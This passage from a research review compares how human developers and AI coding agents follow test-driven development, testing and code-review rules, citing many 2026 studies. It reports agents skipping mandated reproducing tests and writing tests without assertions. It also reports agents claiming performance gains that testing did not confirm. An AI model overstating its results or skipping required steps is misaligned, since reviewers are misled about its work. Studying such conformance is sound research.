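The 5.6% field figure is the share of developers who showed TDD at least once, while the 78% classroom figure is an average share of episodes, so the gap between them can't be read as a 72-point difference in discipline. There is still a real difference, because nearly all of the field developers would have scored close to zero on any share-of-work measure, while the students averaged 78%.

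The most obvious cause is that students in an experiment have to use TDD, whereas developers at work usually need a reason to. Beller and colleagues list several reasons a developer might decline: the research on TDD's benefits is contradictory, some graphical toolkits make it hard to write the test first, and deadlines get in the way. Some developers told them that a piece of code "simply cannot be wrong". Students who are told to use TDD still face these difficulties, which is presumably why those in Hannover and Bari broke the rule so often.

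Developers probably follow TDD more closely when they are being watched. The researchers in Oulu watched the students throughout the session. In the field study, the main reminder that anyone was measuring was the plug-in's display of testing statistics, which only 192 of the 2,200 Eclipse users ever opened. But the pairs in Italy skipped refactoring even with an observer beside them, so observation doesn't ensure that developers follow every step. It may work best for the steps they believe the observer cares about. Several of those pairs seemed to think that the only purpose of TDD was to make them write tests.

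Training matters too, though hours of teaching predict conformance poorly across these studies. In the field, experience seems to matter more. Developers with more than seven years of experience made up 43% of those who followed TDD by a lenient definition, but only about 13% of all users. In Latorre's study, senior developers also learned the cycle faster than juniors.

Finally, the classroom tasks suit TDD unusually well. The bowling exercise came in 13 small pieces with the function names supplied, so the next test was easy to think of. In the replication by Fucci and colleagues, 70% of the students who answered a questionnaire found TDD difficult to apply, and some said that small pieces made it easier. The pairs who had to extend an existing application they only partly knew spent an average of half an hour on each test-first episode. A case study that Baldassarre and colleagues cite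 reports that developers at Nokia Siemens Networks found TDD unsuitable for quick experiments and for bugs that were hard to reproduce. Professionals spend much of their week on such work, but programming exercises don't include it.

No study varied one of these conditions while holding the others constant, so how many points each contributes is unknown. The Hannover study of a reminder comes closest because the team, project and measure stayed the same, but it involved seven people, and their work changed from day to day.

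### The baseline under each condition

A single human baseline for TDD would be misleading. The evidence supports a separate range for each combination of condition and measure.

| Condition | What the figure counts | Defensible range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice, everyday work | Developers who show TDD at least once | 2–6% of everyone; 6–22% of the most active | Beller and colleagues |
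| Project said to use TDD, everyday work | Projects that show it at least once | 8%, or perhaps 20% after allowing for missing records | Beller and colleagues |
| TDD required, exercise of a few hours | All episodes compatible with TDD | About 50–90%, with means of 67% and 78% in the two experiments that report this score | Fucci and colleagues; Fucci and colleagues; Romano and colleagues; Baldassarre and colleagues |
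| TDD required, exercise of a few hours | Test-first episodes only | 22–28% | Baldassarre and colleagues; Romano and colleagues |
| TDD required, five-day student project | New classes whose test was not late | 35–67% | Zazworka and colleagues |
| TDD required, professionals, one month | Time spent following the cycle | 80–90%, from one study | Latorre |

The ends of the 50–90% range are less reliable than the two means because they come from rescoring the Bari and music-application records. Individual developers vary far more than these averages suggest.

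Coding agents are best compared with the rows where somebody required TDD, using the same measure for both. If an agent told to write tests first does so in 40% of its cycles, it does better than the students in Bari and the pairs with the music application. It would seem to fall far short of the 78% from Oulu, but the Oulu measure would also have counted its refactoring and late tests toward its score. None of the studies in the table measured professionals under a standing TDD mandate in their normal jobs after the researchers had left, which is the condition most employers care about.

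## How coding agents test their work, beside comparable human work

Including a test with a bug fix, writing that test before the fix, and running it are separate practices, and an agent may do well on one and badly on another. The submitted files usually show only whether a test exists. Whether the worker wrote the test first and whether they ran it are easier to study in agents, because people's trial commands leave no record, as *Knowledge as Code* (2026) also notes.

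### Agents told to write the test first

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether agents write tests before code. The study ran SWE-agent, a harness for fixing reported bugs, with four models on 497 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues in Python projects. SWE-agent's standard prompt gives a four-step plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. Nothing enforces the plan, so it is an advisory rule. It has no refactoring step, but it shares TDD's central requirement that the test come before the code change. The study counted a reproducing test only if it was new and came before any edit to the application's code.

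The researchers scored coverage and order separately. Coverage is the share of planned steps that appear at least once. The order score is the size of the largest set of steps whose first appearances follow the planned sequence, divided by the number of steps in the plan. An agent that writes its test before looking at the code, then patches and validates, has full coverage but an order score of 3/4.

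Three of the four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) tended to skip the test that reproduces the bug. Repeating the plan every five steps helped DeepSeek-V3 but made little difference to the others' compliance. Even with these reminders, GPT-5 mini covered only 71% of the plan's steps on issues it solved and 75% on issues it did not. It often skipped the test on easy bugs and wrote it for harder ones, as a sensible developer might, but skipping a mandated test is still a violation.

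Devstral-small, the fourth model, covered 99% of the standard plan's steps on solved issues and 97% on unsolved ones, nearly always in order. Most of its runs followed the same four steps even when it was given no plan. When the researchers told it to patch first and write the reproducing test afterwards, its order score fell to 0.75 on solved issues and 0.71 on unsolved ones. One misplaced step out of four lowers the score by exactly 0.25, so Devstral-small must have kept writing the test first in nearly every run. It was following a default sequence, probably learned in training, that happened to match the standard plan.

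On 31 issues from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark, the agents' overall compliance score was 13% lower on average. They gave up early on reproducing the bug and relied on the project's existing tests.

Every model solved fewer issues without the plan, including models that followed it poorly. But in 31 cases, a model reliably solved an issue only when it had no plan. In the cases the researchers inspected, the agent following the plan had written an incorrect test to reproduce the issue and then kept changing its patch to pass that test.

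### A strict TDD procedure

An instruction to "use TDD" can mean different procedures. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) compares written TDD procedures for agents and finds that some include refactoring in each cycle, while one moves it to a separate review stage.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used one of the strictest versions of test-driven development (TDD). An agent attempted the same 500 issues in eight runs, each with a different approach. The TDD instructions forbid production code "except to make a currently failing test pass". The agent must also derive the required behaviour from the issue rather than from the code's current behaviour, confirm that each test fails for the right reason, tidy only the new code, and repeat the cycle for each edge case.

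Other runs told the agent to find the root cause before editing, to explore the whole codebase first, or simply to use its judgement. Together, the eight approaches solved 305 of the 500 issues (61%), counting an issue as solved if any one of them succeeded. No single approach solved as many. The total is weak evidence about TDD, because Mohsin and colleagues publish neither a separate success rate for the TDD runs nor a count of how often the agent followed the TDD order. The experiment shows that different instructions lead an agent to solve different bugs, which is a reason to vary the instructions, but it doesn't show whether an agent would obey a TDD mandate or whether the mandate would be worthwhile.

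### TDD instructions and broken tests

*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) does report TDD's results separately. It focuses on regressions, which are tests that passed before a patch and fail after it. The tool it describes analyses a Python project to find which tests depend on which source files, directly or through other code, and writes the result to a text file called the test map. After changing a file, the agent searches the map for the tests at risk, runs them and repairs what it broke.

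In the first phase, a small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, attempted 100 issues under three conditions. The last row of the table is recalculated from the paper's published counts, excluding five issues that the paper lists as examples of severe regressions.

| | No TDD instructions | TDD instructions | TDD instructions and test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches produced | 86 | 75 | 74 |
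| Tests broken | 562 of 9,245 | 799 of 8,040 | 155 of 8,536 |
| Regression rate | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Regression rate without the five issues | 1.8% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

TDD instructions alone seem to have made matters worse, whereas the map seems to have cut regressions by 70% from the original level. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the long TDD instructions used up space in the model's context window and that the agent attempted more ambitious fixes without knowing what they might break.

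The last row makes both effects look much less certain. On one Django issue, the agent with TDD instructions broke all 352 tests, while the agent without them broke 4. On an issue in the astronomy library Astropy, the TDD agent broke 4 tests, while the agent without the instructions broke all 322. On two more Django issues, the TDD agent broke every test, while the other two conditions produced no patch and so could not break anything. Five issues, including these four, account for 687 of the 799 failures under TDD and 406 of the 562 without it. Without those five issues, the three conditions differ little.

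Dropping the worst cases shows that the headline percentages depend on a handful of patches. But excluding them after seeing the results is not a sound way to estimate a regression rate, because users experience those failures too. The share of patches that broke at least one test was similar throughout, at 30% to 33%. Alonso and colleagues ran no significance tests and acknowledge that smaller effects could be noise at this scale. They measured only outcomes, so nobody knows whether the agent with TDD instructions wrote its tests first.

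A second phase used a different small model and harness on 25 issues. With the map, the agent solved 8 issues instead of 6 and produced 17 patches instead of 10. Neither condition caused any regressions, so this phase can't confirm the earlier reduction.

Stronger models may respond to TDD differently. In web development tests, *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) found that the weakest model benefited only from a tightly controlled form of TDD with small steps, while more capable models did better when they managed the testing and repairs themselves. TDAD's warning is therefore best limited to small models with little room for instructions.

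### Running tests and writing tests that can fail

Mohsin and colleagues also recorded how their base model behaved before any extra training, on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Reproduced the bug first | Ran tests | Ran tests after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 94.4% | 92.1% | 91.9% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 15.7% | 96.3% | 91.3% |
| SWE-PolyBench | 23.3% | 86.2% | 84.5% |
| DeepSWE | 28.7% | 24.4% | 23.5% |
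| SWE-bench Pro | 7.1% | 31.1% | 11.1% |

On Lite, the agent nearly always ran tests but seldom reproduced the bug first. It would usually have met a team's requirement to run tests, but not a requirement to work test-first. On DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro, where the model solved almost nothing on its first attempt, it usually ran no tests.

The 79-point gap between Verified and Lite in the first column is unlikely to reflect a difference in behaviour, because both benchmarks come from the same larger collection of Python issues. The prompts or the way the researchers detected a reproduction may have differed, so the 94.4% is a poor basis for any claim about how often agents test first.

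Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, scored public records of older agents and found much lower rates. Across nine agents, the share of runs with a test before the first edit ranged from 0% to 17%, but six of the nine ran a test within five steps of an edit in at least 85% of their runs. Oderinwale applied the test-first criterion after the runs, so the low figures measure how often agents adopted the practice, not how often they disobeyed an instruction to follow it.

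Claude 4 solved more issues than any other agent in the comparison, yet its rate of testing after an edit was 0%. The labelling method may well have missed its tests. Oderinwale notes that the newer Claude models spent much of their time in the shell, where a test run may look like any other command.

Even a test that is written first and run as required may lack assertions, the lines that compare the program's result with the right answer. In the study by Mohsin and colleagues, the median test from the base model had no assertions, so it could fail only if the program crashed. The researchers then trained the model with rewards for tests that caught deliberately faulty patches. Afterwards, the median test had 11 assertions, and the share of incorrect patches that the model's tests rejected rose from 70% to 87.4%. This suggests that the original model could easily have satisfied a rule requiring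 a test without producing one that gave much protection.

Asking the agent to check its own work was less successful. Mohsin and colleagues told it, after it submitted a patch, to assume the patch was wrong and audit it up to three times. Between 78% and 85% of these audits changed no code, and the agent usually left faulty patches as they were. It solved 36.8% of the issues with audits, compared with 37.8% in single attempts without an audit.

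### Tests in agents' and people's changes

Studies of public repositories compare agents with people, but not under a mandate that applies to both. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined about 1.25 million commits made in 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. They attributed a commit to an agent if its author or co-author field named one, and found 48,563 such commits. Agents added or changed test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% of other commits.

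In the same study, 36% of the agents' commits that touched tests added mocks, compared with 26% of the other commits that touched tests. A mock is a stand-in for something the code depends on, such as a database or a web service. It makes a test fast and repeatable, but the test can keep passing after the real service has changed.

Part of that gap comes from differences between projects. In the 179 repositories with the most agent activity, the median share was 36% for agents and 28% for other commits, which Hora and Robbes classify as a small effect. In 282 repositories with less agent activity, the medians were 27% and 24%, a difference they classify as negligible. Mocks do not account for the agents' lead in testing. By the published counts, 14.6% of all agent commits touched tests without adding a mock, compared with 9.7% of other commits.

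Two weaknesses could bias the comparison in different directions. Developers can use an agent and commit the result under their own name, so the non-agent group probably includes some agent work, which would make the groups look more alike. If agents put more work into each commit than developers do, each agent commit is also more likely to include a test.

In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) dealt with some of this by matching agent pull requests with human ones. They sampled 3,760 pull requests by five agents and looked for a human one in the same repository, opened within 90 days of the agent's and as similar in size as possible. They excluded bots and anyone who had used an agent in that repository. Most of the sample had no suitable match, which left 1,454 pairs from 741 repositories. The median change was 84 lines for agents and 65 for humans.

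Agents included tests in 32.5% of these pull requests and people in 23.7%. This is the study's most reliable comparison because it depends only on which files changed. It doesn't show whether either group wrote the tests before the code or ran them.

Dautovi and Wu divided the work in a change into four levels and examined whether each came with the corresponding kind of check, not only whether a test file was present. A pull request is "matched" at a level if both the work and the check are present, and "build-only" if only the work is. They used a fixed rule for unit tests, which accepts an existing test file with a related name, and a language model for the other three levels.

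| Work and its check | Build-only, agents | Build-only, people | Matched, agents | Matched, people | Adjusted gap in matched, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement and acceptance | 64.8% | 74.0% | 26.8% | 10.0% | +6.8 |
| System design and system test | 56.8% | 70.1% | 33.0% | 15.0% | +10.7 |
| Architecture and integration test | 61.2% | 64.5% | 28.0% | 11.7% | +10.8 |
| Module code and unit test | 42.3% | 48.4% | 57.7% | 51.6% | −1.2 |

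Each level's percentages cover only the changes where that level applied. The researchers predicted that agents would leave more work unchecked than humans, but by their measure agents left less unchecked at all four levels. The build-only difference for integration tests was not significant.

The agents' lead partly reflects how they present their work. They linked an issue in 29.7% of pull requests, compared with 11.6% for people, and a model that judges evidence by reading may give credit for a well-documented change. The adjusted column compares the groups as if they had linked issues and included tests equally often and made changes of the same size, and the unit-test gap disappears. Adjusting for included tests removes some of what the unit-test row is meant to measure, but without it the gap is still only 3.1 points (95% interval −0.4 to 7.1).

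The model's judgements are too unreliable for the other three rows to show which group verifies its work better. When the researchers reran the instrument on identical input, 25% of its verdicts changed. They had required 80% agreement with human labels at every level, but agreement on a sample of 25 pull requests ranged from 4% to 60%. The two human raters also hardly agreed with each other on what had been verified, scoring 0.154 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In matched work, agents led by 2 points under one rater's labels, but people led by 19 points under the labels agreed after discussion.

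### People and agents under the same mandate

None of these studies gave people and agents the same mandated process and scored both alike. The nearest comparison is between the bug-fixing agents, most of which tended to skip the reproducing test, and the students in Bari, who worked test-first in 22% to 28% of their cycles when told to use TDD. The agents had an easier job in one respect, because a bug report usually describes the wrong behaviour and often the right one, which partly specifies the first test, while the students had to invent tests for code that did not exist. The harness also put the plan in the agent's prompt. A project would normally put its rules in a context file, and *Do They Do as They Are Told?* found that adherence to instructions in these files varies sharply by type of instruction and by agent.

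A direct experiment looks feasible. Researchers could give working developers the strict TDD text from Mohsin and colleagues and a sample of the same issues, then score the developers and the agents with the coverage and order measures from Liu and colleagues. They would have to record the developers' terminals as well as their editors.

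## How often code review is skipped or done for form's sake

Code review is harder to measure than testing because a test leaves a file behind, while reading leaves no trace unless the reader writes a comment or presses a button. Researchers therefore count comments, approvals and merges, but a change can have all three without anyone having read it, or none even though a colleague read it line by line.

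A required review can fail to happen in at least four ways:

| What happens | What the record contains | Who breaks a rule that requires a human review |
|---|---|---|
| Direct commit to the main code | A commit with no pull request | Whoever pushed it, a person or an agent |
| The author merges alone | One account opens and merges the pull request, and nobody else takes part | The author or, for an agent's change, usually the person who merged it |
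| Instant approval | An approval without comments, soon after the request | The reviewer, and the author too if they arranged it |
| Review by a bot only | Comments from automated accounts alone | Whoever merged the change |

The last column applies only where a project mandates review, and many don't.

### What developers think of committing without review

Kudrjavets and Rastogi (2023), in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, surveyed 75 engineers, 39 from industry and 36 from open-source projects. Most (62%) had more than ten years' experience. In the industry group, 92% opposed abolishing code review, as did 94% of the open-source group. But 56% of the industry group and 41% of the open-source group thought a project's needs could justify committing code without review. Project needs and the engineer's seniority were the two conditions with the most support.

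These answers concern what the rule should be, so they don't show how many respondents had ever skipped a review. The sample is also small and self-selected. The researchers recruited on social media and through four open-source projects. Two of these, FreeBSD and NetBSD, give trusted developers a lot of freedom to commit on their own judgement. FreeBSD requires a second person to review any "nontrivial" change, but the developer committing the change decides whether it is trivial. Meta's rule, which the paper also quotes, covers every change "without exception".

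In their own careers, Kudrjavets and Rastogi have also seen senior developers with a long record on a project ignore the official review process, or accept each other's changes immediately to "satisfy the process". These observations don't come from the survey, so they are good evidence that the practice exists but don't show how common it is. Ignoring the process lowers a team's review coverage, while trading instant approvals keeps it at 100%.

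The motive in both cases is to avoid delay. The researchers describe developers, mainly in teams of experienced engineers, who are frustrated by waiting hours or days for somebody to approve a fix of one or two lines. In the researchers' experience, senior engineers also doubt that a junior reviewer will find anything. One compromise is to commit first and review later, which 64% of the industry group and 48% of the open-source group thought would speed up their work. The change still gets reviewed, but only if somebody comes back to read it.

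### How much human code gets a review

The highest measured coverage comes from projects that researchers picked because it was high. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, wanted to know whether coverage is related to defects, and looked for open-source projects that had invested seriously in review. They matched each commit in a release to its record in Gerrit, a review tool:

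| Release | Commits matched to a review | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 10,003 of 10,163 | 98% |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 6,795 of 7,106 | 96% |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 344 of 352 | 98% |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 554 of 1,431 | 39% |
| LibreOffice 4.0.0 | 1,679 of 11,988 | 14% |
| Android 4.0.4 | 1,727 of 80,398 | 2% |

McIntosh and colleagues dropped LibreOffice and Android from the analysis because they could match so few commits to reviews. A missing match doesn't prove a missing review, so the low coverage in those two rows may reflect record-keeping more than discipline. The top rows can overstate discipline, because a project can set Gerrit to block unreviewed changes, which produces high coverage by itself.

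Even in Qt, some code had review coverage below the project's average. Coverage never exceeded 10% in the nine components of its serial-port code. Developers started that code before Qt adopted Gerrit and built many of its basic features in an incubation area with lax review rules.

A broader sample gives much lower figures. In *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, Imtiaz and Williams (2022) examined up to ten recent updates of each of the 1,000 most downloaded packages (reusable code that other software downloads) in four languages. They traced the changed lines back to their commits and looked for signs of review on GitHub. This method also covers direct commits, which studies of pull requests miss.

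In the median update, 27.2% of the changed code had been reviewed. Only 11.0% of the 24,610 updates were fully reviewed, and 36.5% were not reviewed at all. The median share of reviewed code was 52.7% for Python packages and 5.9% for JavaScript packages. The JavaScript figure is probably too low, because many of those packages consist largely of generated files that the tool could not trace, and Imtiaz and Williams suspect that these packages are the better-run ones.

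Their test counted a commit as reviewed if it had a GitHub review or if an account other than its author's had merged or committed it. About 40% of the commits that passed did so in the second way. Merging a colleague's change doesn't prove that anybody read it, so the test may overstate how often code was reviewed.

In another respect, the test was too strict. The researchers sent maintainers an analysis of one of their own updates, and 96 replied. Seven said a review had taken place in another tool or in a GitHub discussion. Fifteen objected that the unreviewed commits touched only configuration or documentation. Eight were sole maintainers with nobody to review their code.

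Review coverage was mostly either very low or very high. Imtiaz and Williams attribute the low coverage to small groups of maintainers who review outsiders' contributions but merge their own changes without review. Where coverage was high, the unreviewed changes were often documentation edits or fixes copied from another branch where somebody had already reviewed them.

Only 12.5% of the maintainers who replied always require review, and 28.2% rarely or never do, so most of the unreviewed code probably broke no rule. The 27.2% figure is therefore not a conformance rate. Neither study separates out the projects with an advisory review rule, which are the ones needed for a human baseline.

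### Approval without scrutiny

Google requires review of nearly everything, but its published figures don't show how often review is skipped. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) analysed the logs of 9 million changes, all of which had been reviewed. The logs do show that a normal review is light. Most changes are small and have a single reviewer, who makes no comment beyond authorising the commit.

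An approval without comments may still be a real review, since an engineer can read ten clear lines in a minute and find nothing wrong. McIntosh and colleagues treat a review as doubtful if only the change's author approved it, no other team member commented, or the approval came too soon for a reviewer to have read the change at 200 lines an hour. At that rate, a 50-line change needs at least 15 minutes between upload and approval.

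The speed test misses many hasty reviews because it assumes that the reviewer starts reading as soon as the change arrives. Someone who opens a short request the next morning and approves it after ten seconds passes the test. The true share of hasty reviews must therefore be higher than the measured one. Haste seems most likely with large changes. In the survey by Kudrjavets and Rastogi, engineers' median answer for the largest acceptable review was 800 lines, which takes four hours to read at 200 lines an hour. Few reviewers are likely to spend that long.

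Even when reviewers discuss a change, they may not check what matters. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a pull request to the scheduling software Cal.com in which the coding agent Devin claimed to have made a function 85 times faster. Within three minutes, a maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for the new test. A second maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after it was opened. Any measure of review coverage or participation would count this as a proper review, but nobody reported repeating the speed measurement.

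Qi and colleagues then ran 30 merged performance fixes written by agents. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three improved performance less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. This suggests that a merge is weak evidence that somebody tested the author's claim. The result can't show that reviewers are more careless with agents, because the researchers didn't run any human fixes for comparison.

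### Agents' and people's pull requests in the same repositories

Review habits differ so much between projects that a fair comparison has to use the same projects for both groups. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,616 agent pull requests with 5,574 human ones from the same GitHub repositories. Agpull requests had a recorded review slightly more often than human ones (71.08% against 65.48%). But among pull requests with a review, only 8.08% of those by agents were reviewed solely by humans, compared with 25.21% of those by people.

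The second pair of figures sounds like a large loss of human oversight. It leaves out the pull requests without a review, however, and it doesn't count cases where a human and an AI tool both commented. Recalculated from the published counts as shares of all pull requests, the picture changes:

| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
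| AI reviewers only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Humans and AI reviewers | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Humans only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| **Any human** | **30.1%** | **30.8%** |

Humans took part in reviewing people's and agents' changes about equally often, but AI reviewers joined them more often on agents' changes. Even among people's changes, more than a third were reviewed only by a bot.

The humans' activity differed more between the two groups. In agents' pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% in people's pull requests. A developer who only gives such instructions counts as a participant without having judged the change. Among the remaining comments, Duma and colleagues put "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me") in the same category as a detailed critique.

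Equal participation in review may also be too little for agents' code. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed merged pull requests for 30 days and found that 3.7% of those by agents and 2.3% of those by people received a later fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). A team that reviews code to catch faults therefore has somewhat more reason to read an agent's change than a colleague's.

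Duma and colleagues also report that 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review of any kind. Other writers, including Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, cite this figure as the share without *human* review, but that share is 84%, because it also includes pull requests reviewed only by AI tools.

Neither number measures how often review rules were broken. The count includes pull requests that were never merged, and a maintainer who closes an unwanted one unread breaks no rule. Duma and colleagues also could not distinguish silent approval from no review, so they counted both as unreviewed. The figure also depends heavily on which repositories are included. In those that also supplied the human sample, 29% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 74% (by subtraction) in all the others. Comparing the 61.4% with a human figure would therefore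 mostly show differences between groups of projects.

### Merged changes and the person who started the agent

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, avoid the first of these problems by looking at merged pull requests. They drew a sample of 3,000 repositories that contained work by both agents and people, and retrieved the full history of 2,860. For each project they worked out who had taken part in the review, then averaged across projects:

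| People in the review of a merged change | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' changes get less independent review than people's depends on whether the person who started the agent counts as the author or as a reviewer. If the agent is a tool, that person is the author checking their own work, and only 25% of agents' changes had an independent reviewer, compared with 48% of people's. If the agent is the author, that person counts as an independent reviewer, and the agents' figure rises to about 65%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible.

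The first reading better fits a mandate like Google's, which requires review by another engineer. The person who started the agent can catch its coding errors but would have trouble noticing a mistake in their own instructions, and no colleague learns about the change. A solo developer who only wants a human to look at the code before it is merged could reasonably use the second reading.

In 52% of human developers' merged changes, nobody but the author appears in the review. Not all of these projects required review, but the figure casts doubt on the assumption that human developers normally have a colleague read their work.

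The share of agents' merged pull requests that had no human review fell quickly, from over half in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, according to Agarwal and colleagues. The human rate stayed near 14%. These figures pool all merged pull requests. The 12% and 14% are lower than the averages in the table, which give small and large projects equal weight and include the early months. The agent pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues took from AIDev, a collection that Duma and colleagues also used, date from December 2024 to July 2025. The 61.4% therefore probably describes a period when many developers were still trying agents out.

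The median project merged almost no changes without review, whether they came from agents or people, so skipping was concentrated in a minority of projects. Those projects seem to have chosen which agent changes to merge without review. They skipped review for 69% of agents' test changes but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. For people's changes, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type of change.

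Teams may now review more of the agents' changes but spend less effort on each. Yu and colleagues, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that individual reviewers of agent code approved more and commented less over time. Other measures of how thoroughly reviewers check agents' code conflict. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample, half of the agents' pull requests had no review comments, compared with 38% of the people's. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that an analysis of 278,790 review conversations found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human code. Perhaps reviewers ignore many of the agents' changes and have more trouble with those they do review.

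Merge times suggest that some of the early reviews were cursory. In May 2025, the median time to merge an agent's pull request was about 20 minutes. The median agent pull request in Dautovi and Wu's matched sample was 84 lines long, which takes 25 minutes to read at 200 lines an hour. This is only a rough check, because the samples differ and a developer may have read the code in an editor before opening the pull request. By early 2026, the median merge time had risen to two or three hours for agents' pull requests, compared with about eight hours for humans'.

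### Who broke the rule

Some figures suggest that agents merge their own work. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found that the same account opened and merged 77.5% of agents' merged pull requests and 57.6% of people's. They warn that independent oversight may be limited when the same entity writes and merges a change, especially if that entity is an AI agent.

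The account name doesn't reliably show whether a person or an agent acted, though. Some agents open pull requests under the account of the developer who started them, and Agarwal and colleagues could recognise part of the agents' work only from its branch names. When such a developer merges the result, the same account is recorded as opening and merging the pull request, although the agent opened it and the developer merged it. The same figure also includes changes that a colleague approved before the author merged them, which is the normal procedure at Google and a sound form of review.

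*Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) reports that an automated account approved or carried out the merge in only 54 (0.24%) of the merged agent pull requests. In 33 of them, a human had finished reviewing before the bot completed the merge. The other 21 had no recorded review, but a person may have set the project to merge anything that passed its tests. If merges by software are this rare, most of the 77.5% must be people merging what their own agents wrote.

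An agent that opens a pull request and stops has done what a review mandate requires of an author. If a person then merges the change unread, or accepts a bot-only review as sufficient, the person has broken the rule. Counting either case against the agent would lower its conformance score for a decision it didn't make. Nearly all the unreviewed agent changes in these studies are cases like these, so they are evidence about how people treat agents' work.

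An agent would itself break the review rule if it pushed to the main branch against instructions, merged its own pull request, or failed to request a reviewer when told to. Researchers can learn very little about direct pushes from the studies of pull requests, because a direct push doesn't create one. An agent working in a developer's terminal may have the developer's permissions, which would let it push directly unless the project protects its main branch. The commit may then carry only the developer's name, and a researcher would count it as a human skipping review.

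## Whether people and agents follow written project rules

Open-source projects usually put rules for people in CONTRIBUTING.md and rules for agents in a context file. The rules in both files are advisory unless the project adds a gate.

### Contribution guidelines and what projects did

Elazhary, Storey and colleagues (2019), in *Do as I Do, Not as I Say*, compared the written process of 53 GitHub projects with four weeks of recorded activity. They started with the 100 projects that had the most contributors among those using continuous integration, dropped 28 whose guidelines were very short or only linked elsewhere, and could get activity data for 53 of the remaining 72. About 68% of these projects asked contributors to submit pull requests, but 52 of the 53 had commits on the main branch that the researchers could not link to a pull request. On average, these commits made up 93% of a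 project's total (median 99%).

Elazhary and colleagues conclude that about 68% of the projects diverge significantly from their guidelines. This appears to be the share that prescribe pull requests, because 68% of 53 is 36 projects and at most one of them had no direct commits. If so, one direct commit in four weeks is enough to count a project as diverging, and the 68% doesn't measure how often developers bypass the rule.

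The 93% is an imperfect guide because the links between commits and pull requests are incomplete. The researchers could make those links only from references that developers had written. If a colleague merges the leap-year fix from a pull request with the commit message "Fix leap years" and leaves out the pull request's number, the method may count it as a direct commit, even though it went through the prescribed process. Developers probably left out such references often. Fourteen of the 72 projects asked them to link related items, but the researchers rarely saw anyone do it.

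The way the researchers chose the projects also makes 93% look too high. To qualify, a project needed at least ten pull requests in the week before sampling, at least one of them merged. Missing links seem a more likely explanation for much of the figure, although a project could receive that many pull requests and still do 99% of its work outside them.

Some direct commits also broke no rule. Elazhary and colleagues acknowledge that contribution guidelines don't always apply to a project's core team. Imtiaz and Williams attributed low review coverage to maintainers reviewing outsiders' work but merging their own. If a team has agreed that maintainers may push directly, those who do are following the team's real process, even if it differs from the written one. The study shows that nearly all large projects have exceptions to their written process, but it can't be used to calculate how often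 people break the rules.

Rules about the code itself are easier to check because compliance is visible in the finished files. According to *Adoption and Evolution of Code Style and Best Programming Practices* (2026), 75% of Java repositories that cite Google's style guide met the study's 5% compliance threshold, compared with 65% of those that mention code style in some other way and 66% of those that mention no standard. The comparison excludes rules for Javadoc, the comments that document Java code, because violations were so common.

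Adherence is about ten points higher in projects that cite the guide, though careful teams may be more likely to cite one. The 66% figure is a warning for any study of rule-following, because most of these projects would have looked compliant with a rule they never adopted but that matched their ordinary habits.

### Instructions in context files and agents' commits

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* covers agents in real projects, using 6,541 commits from 268 repositories. The agents were GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. The researchers had far too many instructions to check by hand, so they automated most of the work:

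1. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from 621 versions of context files. It marked 6,552 of them as explicit, concrete and checkable from the files an agent changes.
2. For each of these, another model wrote ten checking scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, one compliant and one not. The researchers accepted a script if it passed at least two of these tests and another script largely agreed with it. This left 4,123 instructions.
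3. They ran each script on the commits that agents made while that version of the context file applied, skipping commits that touched no relevant type of file. Only 2,053 instructions had a commit to check.

Agents followed the average instruction in 59.8% of the commits where it applied. But they followed 54.4% of instructions every time, 37.3% never, and only 8.3% some of the time.

Part of this split comes from having few commits to check. The median instruction had three, and 540 instructions had only one, so they could only score 0% or 100%. But chance alone cannot explain a split this sharp. If agents had a 60% chance of following any instruction in any commit, only about 9% of instructions with five commits would be always or never followed (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵). Among instructions with at least five commits, the actual share was 86%.

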